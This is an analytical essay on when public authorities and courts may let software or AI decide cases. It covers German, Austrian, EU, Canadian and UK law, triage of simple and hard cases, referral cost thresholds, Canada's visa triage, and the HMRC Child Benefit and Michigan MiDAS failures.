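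An authority can sometimes remove its own discretion. For example, a council that may allocate market pitches as it sees fit can bind itself to serve the earliest applicant first, so that allocating a pitch only requires comparing application dates. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call such self-binding guidelines a borderline case of permissible automation. Discretion also affects what happens when an authority automates a decision without permission. If the decision only applied a plain rule, it is unlawful, but the breach may have no consequences because scholars treat it as an error of form. If the decision needed discretion, it may be void.

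Under German tax law, whether a decision can be automated depends on the individual case rather than the norm being applied. The tax office may assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Such a reason exists when software flags an anomaly, a random check selects the return, or the taxpayer asks for an official in a special section of the form. The tax office can therefore automate an ordinary return and send an unusual one to staff, even though the same provisions govern both.

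Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 contains neither of the federal restrictions and instead requires regular checks on the algorithms. In the second half of 2026, the Bavarian parliament opened discretionary decisions to AI, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Florian Herrmann, the minister in charge, thought AI would be most useful at first for grants, public procurement, the licensing of markets and simple building permits. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a blank cheque and wanted people to decide wherever experience and tact count. Herrmann replied that people also make decisions that fail in court.

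The newspaper referred both to AI taking decisions and to "AI-supported" decisions, which could involve very different degrees of delegation. The Bayerischer Philologenverband's comment on the draft, *Stellungnahme des Bayerischen Philologenverbandes zum Entwurf des Fünften Modernisierungsgesetzes Bayern* (2026), describes the clause as allowing both AI and fully automatic systems, which suggests that AI could take decisions itself.

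Austria had been stricter than Germany. A person had to approve every written decision, and the explanatory notes to the government's bill, published by the Austrian Parliament, acknowledged that this ruled out full automation. On 23 September 2026 the lower house voted to allow full automation, whether by rule engine or by AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, reported that under the notes, discretion and vague legal terms don't automatically rule out automation, for instance where a decree has already settled how officials use their discretion. A ministry decides by regulation which types of case to automate, and if it hasn't, an authority may decide for itself.

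In return, the authority has to keep a "determining influence" over the process. It must test the system beforehand, be able to trace how it works, check it continually, and be able to stop a case and pass it to a person. It must also label each decision as made by a machine. The recipient then has two weeks to object and doesn't have to give reasons. An objection cancels the decision, and a person has to make a new one. Recipients of automated penalty notices don't have this right and can use only the older remedies.

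APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports the objections in parliament. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens complained that authorities, not parliament, would choose what to automate, and that nobody had settled who is responsible for mistakes. Veit Dengler, an independent, wanted the law to separate conventional automation from generative AI. This distinction matters because the safeguards suit conventional automation better. An official can trace a rule engine's decision line by line, but Cornelißen pointed out that a language model's decision is much harder to explain, and recommended rule-based systems wherever they are good enough.

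### Effect, field of use and impact

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing of their data if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Austria's right to object is meant to be one such safeguard.

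The article does not distinguish between rules and standards. Losing a benefit for having £1 too much in savings has the same legal effect as losing it for living with a partner, so software needs an exception to make either decision. But if an inspection doesn't significantly affect the vendor, software can decide which vendor to inspect tomorrow without an exception, however much discretion the inspectorate has.

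The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on Schufa, a German credit-scoring company, largely stops offices from getting around the word "solely" by having a member of staff sign every decision. Schufa only supplied scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that the score counts as an automated decision if the bank's refusal depends heavily on it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's objection that heavy reliance is harder to prove than the absence of a person. If officials follow a model's recommendation in 990 of 1,000 files, they may be deferring to it, or the model may nearly always be right.

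The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, regulates systems mainly according to their use. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who gets essential benefits, and also lists uses in migration, courts and dispute resolution. Providers and users of high-risk systems have duties such as managing risks, keeping logs and ensuring human oversight, but the Act doesn't require a person to decide every case. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending package, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Cornelißen reported. Faber (2026) warned in *Was der EU AI Act für die Verwaltung bedeutet* that the Act could badly slow down German town halls, which hope that AI will make up for a wave of retirements.

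A system in a listed field is not classed as high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or turning free text into structured data, and doesn't pose a significant risk. This exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A model that copies a balance from a bank statement may therefore qualify for the exception, but one that judges from a claimant's file whether two people are a couple almost certainly won't. Rule engines whose conditions people have written entirely by hand generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The Act therefore roughly separates rules from standards, because the two usually need different kinds of software. The Act would also have left out most of Colorado's faulty benefits software.

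Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, including to the software that sorts visa applications. It uses the four impact levels from the questionnaire that departments complete. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. This makes the weakness of adding up points more serious, because a system that could do grave harm might in principle stay at Level II and decide alone.

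| Law | Criterion | Scope | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Whether the authority has discretion or a margin of assessment | Administrative acts outside tax and social law | No full automation if it has either; otherwise only with specific legal permission |
| Germany, tax code | Whether the individual case gives a reason to involve an official | Tax assessments | Automatic unless software, a random check or the taxpayer brings in an official |
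| Austria, section 18a | Whether a ministry or authority has listed the type of case | Written administrative decisions | Automatic, with tests, spot checks, a label and usually a right to a human decision |
| EU, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data | Unlawful unless a contract, legislation or explicit consent provides an exception |
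| EU AI Act | Field of use | AI in listed fields, except for narrow procedural and similar minor tasks | Duties from December 2027, including human oversight, but no general bar on automatic decisions |
| Canada's directive | Impact level | Automated decisions by federal departments | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |

None of these laws applies to the British benefit office. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions, whatever kind of norm they involve, if an officer is responsible for its operation. Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but relaxed it in 2025. Automatic decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful if people can make their case, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records in many benefit claims.

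Of the criteria in the table, effect on the person seems the best for deciding when people need protection, because it measures what they stand to lose. But it doesn't show which protection would help. Either a human reviewer or a second program can correct an arithmetical mistake in a savings total, but on the couple question, the reviewer may be the only one in the office who can say what the norm requires.

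### Courts and the consent of the parties

Courts have set stricter limits on AI than most authorities have. In September 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced joint guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. AI may help with certain supporting tasks, but it may not replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation, and judging remains the exclusive responsibility of judges, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The guidelines are intended particularly for courts that have no authorised, secure AI tool of their own, according to the Court of Québec's *Judges’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

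Other Canadian courts take the same view. The national Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines also reserve decisions to judges, according to Torys' *AI will not be judging you*. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* rules out automating legal reasoning in the court's pilot project. The Federal Court told Canadian Lawyer that it would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public, which leaves open the possibility of using it after a consultation.

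The Quebec guidelines reserve decisions according to who holds the office, regardless of the type of norm. A judge may not let a model decide whether a claim met a three-year deadline, even if both sides agree on the dates. Having judges apply plain rules themselves takes time, but courts also decide cases in which the government is a party, and a government that supplied or controlled the model could influence every judgment at once. The danger is the same whether the judgment applies a rule, such as a deadline, or a standard, such as reasonable speed.

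India's courts have a backlog of more than 50 million cases. On 21 November 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court proposed AI courts that would grant divorces by mutual consent at any hour, as Roy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*. Bagchi described these cases as "completely non-adjudicatory exercises". He also wanted AI to decide requests for an early hearing and to give procedural directions, such as extensions of time. In disputes over bounced cheques, land acquisition and unpaid money, a model would give judges a predicted verdict before the lawyers began to argue.

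Bagchi's proposal doesn't divide decisions into those governed by rules and those that need discretion. Choosing who gets an early hearing involves weighing the litigant's age, the backlog and other circumstances, yet he would take that choice away from judges completely. A bounced cheque case is usually simpler, but he would leave the verdict with the judge. His proposal makes more sense as a distinction between managing a case and settling a dispute, although a ninety-year-old litigant who waits four years for a hearing may never get the dispute settled.

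Divorce by consent also requires an easily missed judgement about whether both people agreed freely. Under India's Hindu Marriage Act, the couple must have lived apart for at least a year and agreed to end the marriage, and the court must be satisfied that nobody obtained the agreement by force, fraud or undue influence. Software can check the dates and signatures. But if a husband has threatened to keep the children unless his wife signs, the papers will look the same as those of a couple who agree. An AI court would need some way for her to speak privately to a person, because the case is suitable for automation only if she consents.

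In arbitration, parties who can't agree on a result agree instead on someone outside the courts to decide it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. If both sides opt in, the system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before the association issues it. The parties therefore haven't, strictly speaking, delegated the decision to a machine, unless the reviewer approves whatever it drafts.

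Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* suggested arbitration as a testing ground in 2019. He expected businesses to accept AI arbitrators, for their speed and low cost, long before the public would accept AI judges in criminal trials. A consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results, then endorse an arbitrator that reached those results. This would help with standards in particular, because the two groups would settle part of what "fair" means before a dispute arose.

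Parties who agree to let one person decide their dispute have not agreed to let someone or something else decide it. On 22 April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award in a dispute between an association of care homes and the province's health agency, because the arbitrator had relied on precedents that did not exist and that AI had probably made up. According to The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, Judge Martin Sheehan held that an arbitrator may not delegate the power to decide to a third party, much less to a language model. The parties had chosen a particular person, so an arbitrator who used even a flawless model without telling them would have broken the same agreement.

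Consent works as a criterion when people can refuse without losing much. Two construction firms with lawyers can compare an AI arbitrator with a human one and pick either. But a claimant with no money for food will choose a model's answer today over an official's in twelve weeks, whatever the model's quality. A benefit office that wants to rely on consent would have to keep the wait for an official reasonably short, which removes part of the saving from using AI.

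### Whether a person should decide at equal accuracy

Suppose tests show that a model is as accurate as officials on both the savings limit and the couple question. People who would still want an official to decide usually argue that claimants are owed the real reasons for a decision, a hearing, and someone who is accountable for the result.

Reasons are useful because people can act on them. If the office tells Louise that it treats her and Andy as a couple because of their joint bank account, she can show that they use the account only to pay the heating bill. This won't help her if the model based its answer on other details and generated the explanation afterwards. But people can also decide on one basis and give another as their explanation, as the judges in the war-crimes experiment did.

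Volokh turned this into an argument for AI judges. Human judges often issue one-line decisions that people accept because they trust the judge. An AI judge has no character or record of service to trust, so it would have to justify each decision in writing, and readers could see whether the justification was sound. He proposed comparing AI with average human judges on the same cases. A panel of experts would say whether each opinion persuaded them, without knowing which ones the AI wrote. If the AI's opinions persuaded them at least as often as the human judges' did, the AI would be good enough to make decisions rather than just draft them.

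The ten tasks Volokh suggested as an illustration would be far too few. If the average judge persuades the panel in eight cases out of ten, an AI that persuades it 60 per cent of the time in the long run still has about a one-in-six chance of reaching eight. With 100 cases, its chance of reaching 80 is practically zero.

The main difficulty, which a larger sample wouldn't remove, is that an opinion can persuade without disclosing why the decision came out as it did. Volokh's AI judge would write the best argument for each possible result and adopt the most persuasive one. On a question that divides experienced officials, good opinions for both results may persuade a panel that reads only one of them, so slightly better wording could decide whether Louise keeps her benefit. An office can test a model in a way it can't test a judge, by removing the joint account from the file and running the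 case again. If the answer stays the same, the account didn't decide it.

Under a rule, it matters much less whether the stated reasons are the real ones. If the limit is £16,000, a claimant with £16,300 can see that the refusal is correct, however the machine reached it. Under a standard, the factors in the letter could support either answer, so the claimant has to trust that a person or machine weighed them as described. Real reasons also matter under a rule when the facts are disputed, for example when it is unclear who owns the money in an account shared with an elderly mother.

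A hearing brings out facts that the file lacks, so German law requires authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. A language model can read a letter about the mother's pension, so this purpose doesn't always need a person. Under a standard, a claimant can also use the hearing to argue about what the norm should mean. Louise might say that paid care should never count towards being a couple, and an official who finds this convincing can raise it with colleagues, who may change the guidance. The same argument may lead a model to decide in her favour without changing its instructions for the next case. The savings limit leaves no room for such an argument in the office, because only Parliament or ministers can change the figure.

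The demand that someone be answerable is harder to meet by improving the model. Volokh regarded a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as "means to an end", which was fair and sound results at a reasonable cost. If an AI delivers those results, he saw no need for the oath. His argument is convincing for decisions that turn out well. But after a failure such as Robodebt, people also want to know who approved the method and who ignored the warnings. They want those people to face consequences, and a model can't resign or give evidence about its motives to a royal commission.

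An office can meet this demand for a rule without a person deciding each case. Parliament answers for the £16,000, and a named officer answers for the program, as the Social Security Act already provides. If the program counts the wrong assets, that officer can explain the mistake and correct it. An officer in charge of a model that decides the couple question is in a weaker position. The model supplies part of the norm's content in every decision, so the officer would be answering for choices that nobody in the office made or could have listed beforehand. Austria's suggestion that a decree first settle how the discretion is used would solve this, because a minister would answer for the decree. But to the extent that the decree settles the answers, it replaces the standard with rules, which will fit some cases badly.

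Volokh argued that AI judges in the United States would generally need special constitutional authorisation, even if tests showed they were good enough to decide cases. That authorisation would need broad support, which he thought would probably build up through experience with AI in lesser roles.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagined a new republic in 2030 that gives all its judging to a language model called Judge.AI, while human legislators still write the laws. Any citizen can ask Judge.AI whether a planned action would be legal, and the answer binds it later. Kieffaber argued that textualists, who want judges to follow the enacted words, must regard this as a utopia because their method aims at predictability. In his view, safeguards such as the separation of powers exist to contain human failings, so the republic could do without them. He thought the remaining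 objections were moral, and that anyone who makes them needs a complete account of what is objectively good.

Binding answers would help most with standards, because Louise could ask about moving in with Andy and rely on the reply. An office could offer them today by promising to honour an advance answer for a year, even if it changes its model.

Yet a predictable answer may still be one that no legislator chose. Kieffaber's Judge.AI reads words with "perfect mathematical accuracy", which assumes that they have a precise meaning. Unlike "£16,000", "living together as a married couple" often has none, and in those cases Judge.AI would have to make law, which the republic reserved for human legislators. Schauer's presumptive rules are a position between formalism and moralism, though Kieffaber insisted that there was none. A court can follow the text in nearly every case and still refuse to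 let a murderer inherit, without first working out a complete theory of the good.

Apart from disputes about the facts, that power to depart from a rule is the main reason to involve a person when the rule is plain. Austria's right to object would let a claimant who has £17,000 in savings and owes £30,000 have an official review the decision. But if the official has to apply the same limit and the savings are undisputed, the claim will be refused again. Human review changes the result of such a case only if the law also lets the reviewer make an exception.

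## Separating simple cases from hard ones

An office that applies a standard can decide ordinary cases automatically and send unusual ones to officials, as the German tax office does. On the couple question, for example, a model could decide the cases that are obvious from the file. A case is simple if its outcome follows from the norm and the established facts without contested judgement, and hard if it needs judgement about the norm, the facts or an exception. Triage is the step that sends each case to automatic decision or to a person.

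### From intake to decision

At intake, the office collects the claimant's form, documents and records and converts them into data that software can read. If a document is missing, the case should wait until someone obtains it. The software then looks for signs that the case may be hard. In a savings claim, these might include a joint account, a plot of land, a large withdrawal shortly before the claim, or a letter about something the form didn't ask. The software checks the signs against a list or combines them into a score, which it compares with a threshold. Depending on the result, the case goes into the automatic stream or joins the officials' queue.

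Triage can miss a hard case and send it to automatic decision, or needlessly refer a simple case to a person. A stricter threshold means fewer missed hard cases but more needless referrals, and only better signals can reduce both.

If a simple case is referred to an official unnecessarily, the official can just decide it. But no official sees a hard case that is wrongly treated as simple, so the office needs other ways to move it out of the automatic stream. Random checks will find a few of these cases. Claimants can find more because they know facts the form may not cover, such as Louise's knowledge that Andy pays her to look after him. Offices should make it easy for claimants and staff to take a case out of the automatic stream, and hard for a manager with a backlog to move cases into it.

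### Three ways to recognise a simple case

The oldest method is a list of fixed conditions written by staff. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses one for study permits. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* gives the example of an applicant who is under 21, has sent every required document and has no adverse information on file. An officer confirms that the documents are there, so even this simple list relies on a person to check one of its conditions.

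Anyone can read such a list and argue about it. The way staff have written it determines whether software or an official decides an unexpected case. If software decides only the claims that meet every listed condition, a claim involving a new kind of asset goes to an official, because the asset isn't on the list. If software decides every claim except the listed exceptions, it decides that one too.

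The second method uses a predictor trained on past outcomes, and triage treats a case as simple if the predictor is nearly certain of approval. The predictor can find useful combinations of features that no official would have thought of. But it measures how predictable officials are, which isn't the same as how simple the case is. If officials have always refused a certain group without looking closely, those refusals will be among its most confident predictions. It also has few past examples to learn from in unusual cases. Even if officials approved all 50 earlier applicants who fitted some pattern, the true approval rate could still be as low as 94 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

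The third method is to have the model that decides each case also report its confidence, or decline to answer. A language model might detect that a claimant's letter contradicts the form, even if nobody had listed that as a signal of a hard case. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence.

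### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that the AI has a chance a of deciding a particular case wrongly and an official has a chance h. Let C be the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of having an official review the case. Delegating the case has an expected cost of a × C, and referring it costs R + h × C. Delegation is cheaper when

a − h < R / C.

If a review costs £40 and a wrong decision costs £2,000, a review is worth paying for only when the AI's chance of error exceeds the officials' by more than 40/2,000, or two percentage points. If officials would get such a case wrong 3 per cent of the time, the office should delegate it as long as the AI's chance of error is below 5 per cent.

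The formula adapts the reject option, which C. K. Chow developed between 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could reject an unclear character for a fixed penalty. Chow's version has no h, so the machine should reject a character when its chance of misreading it exceeds R / C. Officials make mistakes too, so an office has to compare their error rate with the machine's.

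The margin shrinks as the stakes rise.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Margin with a £40 review |
|---|---|
| £200 | 20 percentage points |
| £2,000 | 2 percentage points |
| £20,000 | 0.2 percentage points |
| £200,000 | 0.02 percentage points |

A margin of 0.2 points is hard to verify. Even if officials never made mistakes, the AI would have to decide about 1,500 test cases without an error before the office could be 95 per cent confident that the AI's error rate was below 0.2 per cent.

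The error rates in the formula are for the particular case, and an average can be badly misleading. Suppose an office has 1,000 cases, and the AI gets 1 per cent of the 900 simple ones wrong and 21 per cent of the 100 hard ones, while officials get 2 per cent of both kinds wrong. The AI's average error rate is 3 per cent, which is within the two-point margin, so the office might delegate everything.

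| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Cost of mistakes | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide everything | 20 | £40,000 | £40,000 | £80,000 |
| AI decides everything | 30 | £60,000 | £0 | £60,000 |
| AI decides simple cases, officials hard ones | 11 | £22,000 | £4,000 | £26,000 |

If triage is perfect, dividing the cases costs less than half as much as delegating them all. Each missed hard case adds £340 to the expected cost, while each needless referral adds £60, so this office should accept several needless referrals to avoid one missed hard case.

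A wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant rarely do equal harm, so automatic refusals and automatic grants need different thresholds. Suppose that wrongly refusing a benefit costs £4,000, because the claimant may lose a home, that wrongly granting it costs £500, and that an official's review costs £40. If officials make no mistakes, the office should grant a claim automatically when the chance that the claimant is not entitled is below 8 per cent (£40/£500). It should refuse one automatically only when the chance that the claimant is entitled is below 1 per cent (£40/£4,000). Officials should decide the rest. A single threshold of 2 per cent would send them many claims that are 95 per cent certain to be valid, and would automatically refuse people with a 1.5 per cent chance of being entitled. For a firearms licence, a wrongful grant would probably be more harmful than a wrongful refusal.

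An office that follows the formula mechanically can make bad decisions. If an official and a model would each get a case wrong 30 per cent of the time, the office would delegate the case to save £40, even though such cases are among its most doubtful. That may be acceptable when the doubt is about the value of a field, but when it is about what living as a couple means, the office should refer the case so that somebody can answer for the choice.

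The cost of review should also include the harm to the claimant from waiting. If a month in the queue costs the claimant £100, R rises to £140 and the margin to seven points. An office that employs too few officials can therefore make worse automatic decisions look justified.

### Whether models decline when they should

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models decline to answer when the legal authority they need is missing. The test used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing an earlier case. The model had to choose which of five statements described what the earlier case had decided, or answer that none did. In 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer.

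Six language models picked a statement anyway in 38 to 86 per cent of those passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. They picked a statement in 30 to 61 per cent of the passages. The table shows two models of each kind. Its accuracy column comes from the ordinary version of the test, in which the correct statement is always present.

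| Model | Kind | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Picked a statement when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 78% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 88% | 38% | 4% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 88% | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 67% | 86% | 2% |

The last two columns correspond to missed hard cases and needless referrals. Gemini and pplx-decider were equally accurate on the ordinary test, but pplx-decider was much more likely to choose a statement when none was right. An office that chose its model by accuracy alone wouldn't see this difference. In a benefit office, the equivalent mistake would be to apply the nearest paragraph of the guidance to an asset the guidance doesn't cover.

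A decision model's probabilities let the user choose how cautious it should be, for example by referring every case in which "none" has a probability above 20 per cent. This helps only to the extent that the model gives "none" a higher probability when the authority is missing. If Demir had drawn one passage with the right statement and one without it, the four models would have given "none" a higher probability for the passage without it between 73 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

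Using two models together reduced the mistakes. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of all passages. Needless reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. Demir scores such a system by

k × wrong citations + needless reviews,

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. On these figures, adding the second model is worthwhile if k is above about 1.1. With costs of £2,000 and £40, k would be 50. At a k of only 10, the best policy for most pairs of models already sent more than half of the passages to a person, so an office with those costs would save much less staff time than the accuracy scores suggest.

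These results may not hold in a benefit office. Demir used mostly cheap models and ran the language models at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models may decline more reliably. The right answer was also missing from almost a third of the passages. If it were missing from only 2 per cent of an office's cases, a model with Gemini's error rates would still fail to refer 38 per cent of those cases, and more than three-quarters of its referrals would be needless.

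### Canada's visitor visas

IRCC has used triage on visitor visa applications since 2018. It started with online applications from China and India and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note for the minister. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across all the department's programmes. An officer can refuse a visitor visa if not satisfied that the applicant will leave Canada at the end of the stay. That test is a standard, so in the simple cases IRCC is delegating part of a decision governed by a standard.

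Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* uses released government files to describe the two sets of rules the software applies. For China, officers in Beijing wrote the first set, using statistics and earlier applications. A program produced the second by searching past decisions for combinations of characteristics that reliably led to the same outcome. It arranged them in a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that sends each applicant down one path. Lawyers, policy experts, officers and data analysts review the rules before IRCC uses them, and the software can't change them by itself.

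If an application counts as routine, the software approves its eligibility. An officer then checks for criminal and security problems, makes the final decision and can overturn the eligibility approval. An officer fully reviews all other applications. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, but its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) discloses one signal, that Canada approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years.

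IRCC gives less power to software that has learned from past decisions than to some software that follows officers' rules. The three examples in the table come from IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

| Application | Source of the rules | What software can approve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic travel authorisation | Officers | The whole application |
| Work permit extension | Officers | Eligibility |
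| Visitor visa from abroad | Officers and past decisions | Eligibility |

There is little public evidence on how well the visa triage works. IRCC reported in 2022 that the system made the eligibility assessment of simple files 87 per cent faster, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. IRCC also has officers fully review some of the applications that the software would have approved, which can reveal hard cases it missed. But this check compares the software with officers, so it can't detect mistakes that both make.

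The government's National Research Council reviewed the modelling and praised the decision tree for its transparency. It suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because its decisions are easier to explain. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the review dates from 2018, so it predates both the federal directive on automated decisions and the model for the rest of the world. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Is This Not Enough?* that the impact assessment describes bias tests and logs of officers' overrides but repeatedly notes that many such records aren't public. The override logs would be especially useful because they would show how often officers disagreed with an automatic approval. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reported in 2026 that no independent review has examined whether the system's outcomes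 are uneven.

According to the assessment, officers don't see the rules or the software's analysis, which should keep triage from influencing them. Yet IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, and that training would be pointless if they couldn't tell which files the software hadn't approved. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that officers seem to spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application, and that they become more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once a system has marked it high-risk.

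### Approving automatically but never refusing

IRCC's software can approve eligibility, but it can't refuse an application or recommend a refusal, so a person has to consider every refusal and can answer for it. Of the two thresholds, IRCC has set the one for automatic refusal at zero.

The policy also avoids a legal objection. Pasquale (2021) argued in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people are owed a chance to explain themselves, a human decision, an explanation and an appeal. People whose applications succeed have little need of these protections, but if software could refuse routine cases, whoever defined "routine" would also decide who lost them.

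One cost of banning automatic refusals is that officials must handle even hopeless cases. Suppose 150 of an office's 1,000 claimants are clearly not entitled. Having officials refuse them costs £40 each, or £6,000 in total. If software wrongly refused 1 per cent of them, at £4,000 a mistake, the expected harm would also be £6,000. The ban pays for itself if the software's error rate on these cases would be above 1 per cent, and an office that can't measure such a small rate has good reason to keep the ban. When the rule is plain and the facts are undisputed, as when a claimant reports £60,000 in a savings account, the ban mostly adds delay.

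Wrong approvals can go unnoticed because few people report them. An officer still sees every visitor visa file, but a benefit office that pays out automatically might have no such check. It could later demand the money back from a claimant who has spent it.

The more serious harm may be to people whose applications the software does not approve. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined a similar IRCC tool for people in Canada sponsored for permanent residence by a spouse or partner. In 2022, applications took 7.7 months on average when the tool approved eligibility automatically and 9.5 months when officers assessed it. The tool sent almost all Haitian applicants to manual assessment, and they waited twice as long for a final decision. IRCC had intended to use the staff time it saved to speed up the manual cases, but it did not monitor whether waiting times fell for everyone.

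In its reply, *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023), IRCC argued that it couldn't make the waits equal because the manual cases often need more work. An officer may have to request missing information, examine an unfamiliar foreign marriage certificate or check who has custody of a child. IRCC added that the tool neither delays applications nor moves routine ones up the queue. The Auditor General accepted that complexity might explain some of the difference, but found that IRCC hadn't examined how much. The two averages therefore can't show how much of the gap the tool caused. The audit didn't cover visitor visas, so it is unknown whether they have a similar gap.

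Where places are limited, a quick approval for one person can mean a longer wait for another. Canada's Auditor General found that the immigration department, IRCC, was finalising automatically approved spousal applications faster to meet its admission targets, while others were left waiting. An office that automates only approvals should therefore set a maximum wait for cases that officers review manually, and move staff to those cases when waits approach it.

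When a visit has a fixed date, a delay can do as much harm as a refusal. Das and colleagues analysed roughly 3,200 Reddit posts, including one by a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth and was deciding whether to apply again after a refusal. Applicants in the posts compared bank balances and waiting times to work out what the system requires. The posts can't show how common such troubles are, because only about 5 per cent came from groups specifically about visitor visas and people with problems are more likely to post. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how triage classified them. Refused applicants can go to court or ask IRCC to reconsider, but someone in the slow queue has no decision to contest.

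## Why hard cases are taken for simple ones

Cases are triaged as simple on outward signs, such as a complete form, consistent records, a close match with earlier files and no objections. A hard case can show all of these signs and so be decided automatically. The same signs mislead people, so some of the best evidence on why hard cases are taken for simple ones comes from offices and courts where staff made the decisions.

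### Facts missing from the record

Parents can generally claim Child Benefit only while they live in the UK. In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, used Home Office travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the public spending watchdog, explains what went wrong. The records came mainly from details airlines submit before departure, so they showed who intended to fly, whether or not they did. A claimant with an outbound flight and no return flight looked like someone who had emigrated.

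The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that one of these claimants never boarded her plane because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border also seemed to have left for good. In both cases the data lacked the decisive fact, and what it did include looked like clear evidence against the claimant.

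The Home Office had advised HMRC not to rely on the travel data alone. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12 per cent of the matches. When HMRC expanded the scheme, it had only temporary staff available. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October 2025 it had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one. It later confirmed that 59 per cent of these claimants, about 14,000, were eligible.

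HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided to suspend and end payments. Having staff decide did little good at the start because they were looking at the same incomplete record. The payroll check helped because it added a second source of information, although it would still have missed self-employed parents.

### Silence read as agreement

HMRC gave claimants a month to prove they lived in the UK and ended the payments of those who didn't reply. Some of the 38 per cent it classed as ineligible may therefore have been eligible parents who never answered.

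Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated silence as proof of fraud. From 2013 to 2015, its MiDAS system looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found one. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the agency's decision rules required a finding that the claimant had knowingly deceived it, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The questionnaire didn't mention this, although a consulting firm had advised the agency to make sure that claimants didn't think replying was voluntary.

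Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving unemployment benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she didn't answer it. She admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved before the agency wrote to her. She accepted that she had reported her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake.

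Telling a mistake from a lie is the hard part of a fraud case, and MiDAS had no way of doing it. Silence is evidence of fraud only if people who lied are more likely to stay silent than people who didn't, and even then the evidence may be weak. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claimants with a discrepancy lied, and that 60 per cent of the liars and 40 per cent of the others don't answer the letter. That makes 60 silent claimants who lied and 360 who didn't. A system that treats silence as an admission would wrongly accuse 86 per cent of the people who didn't reply.

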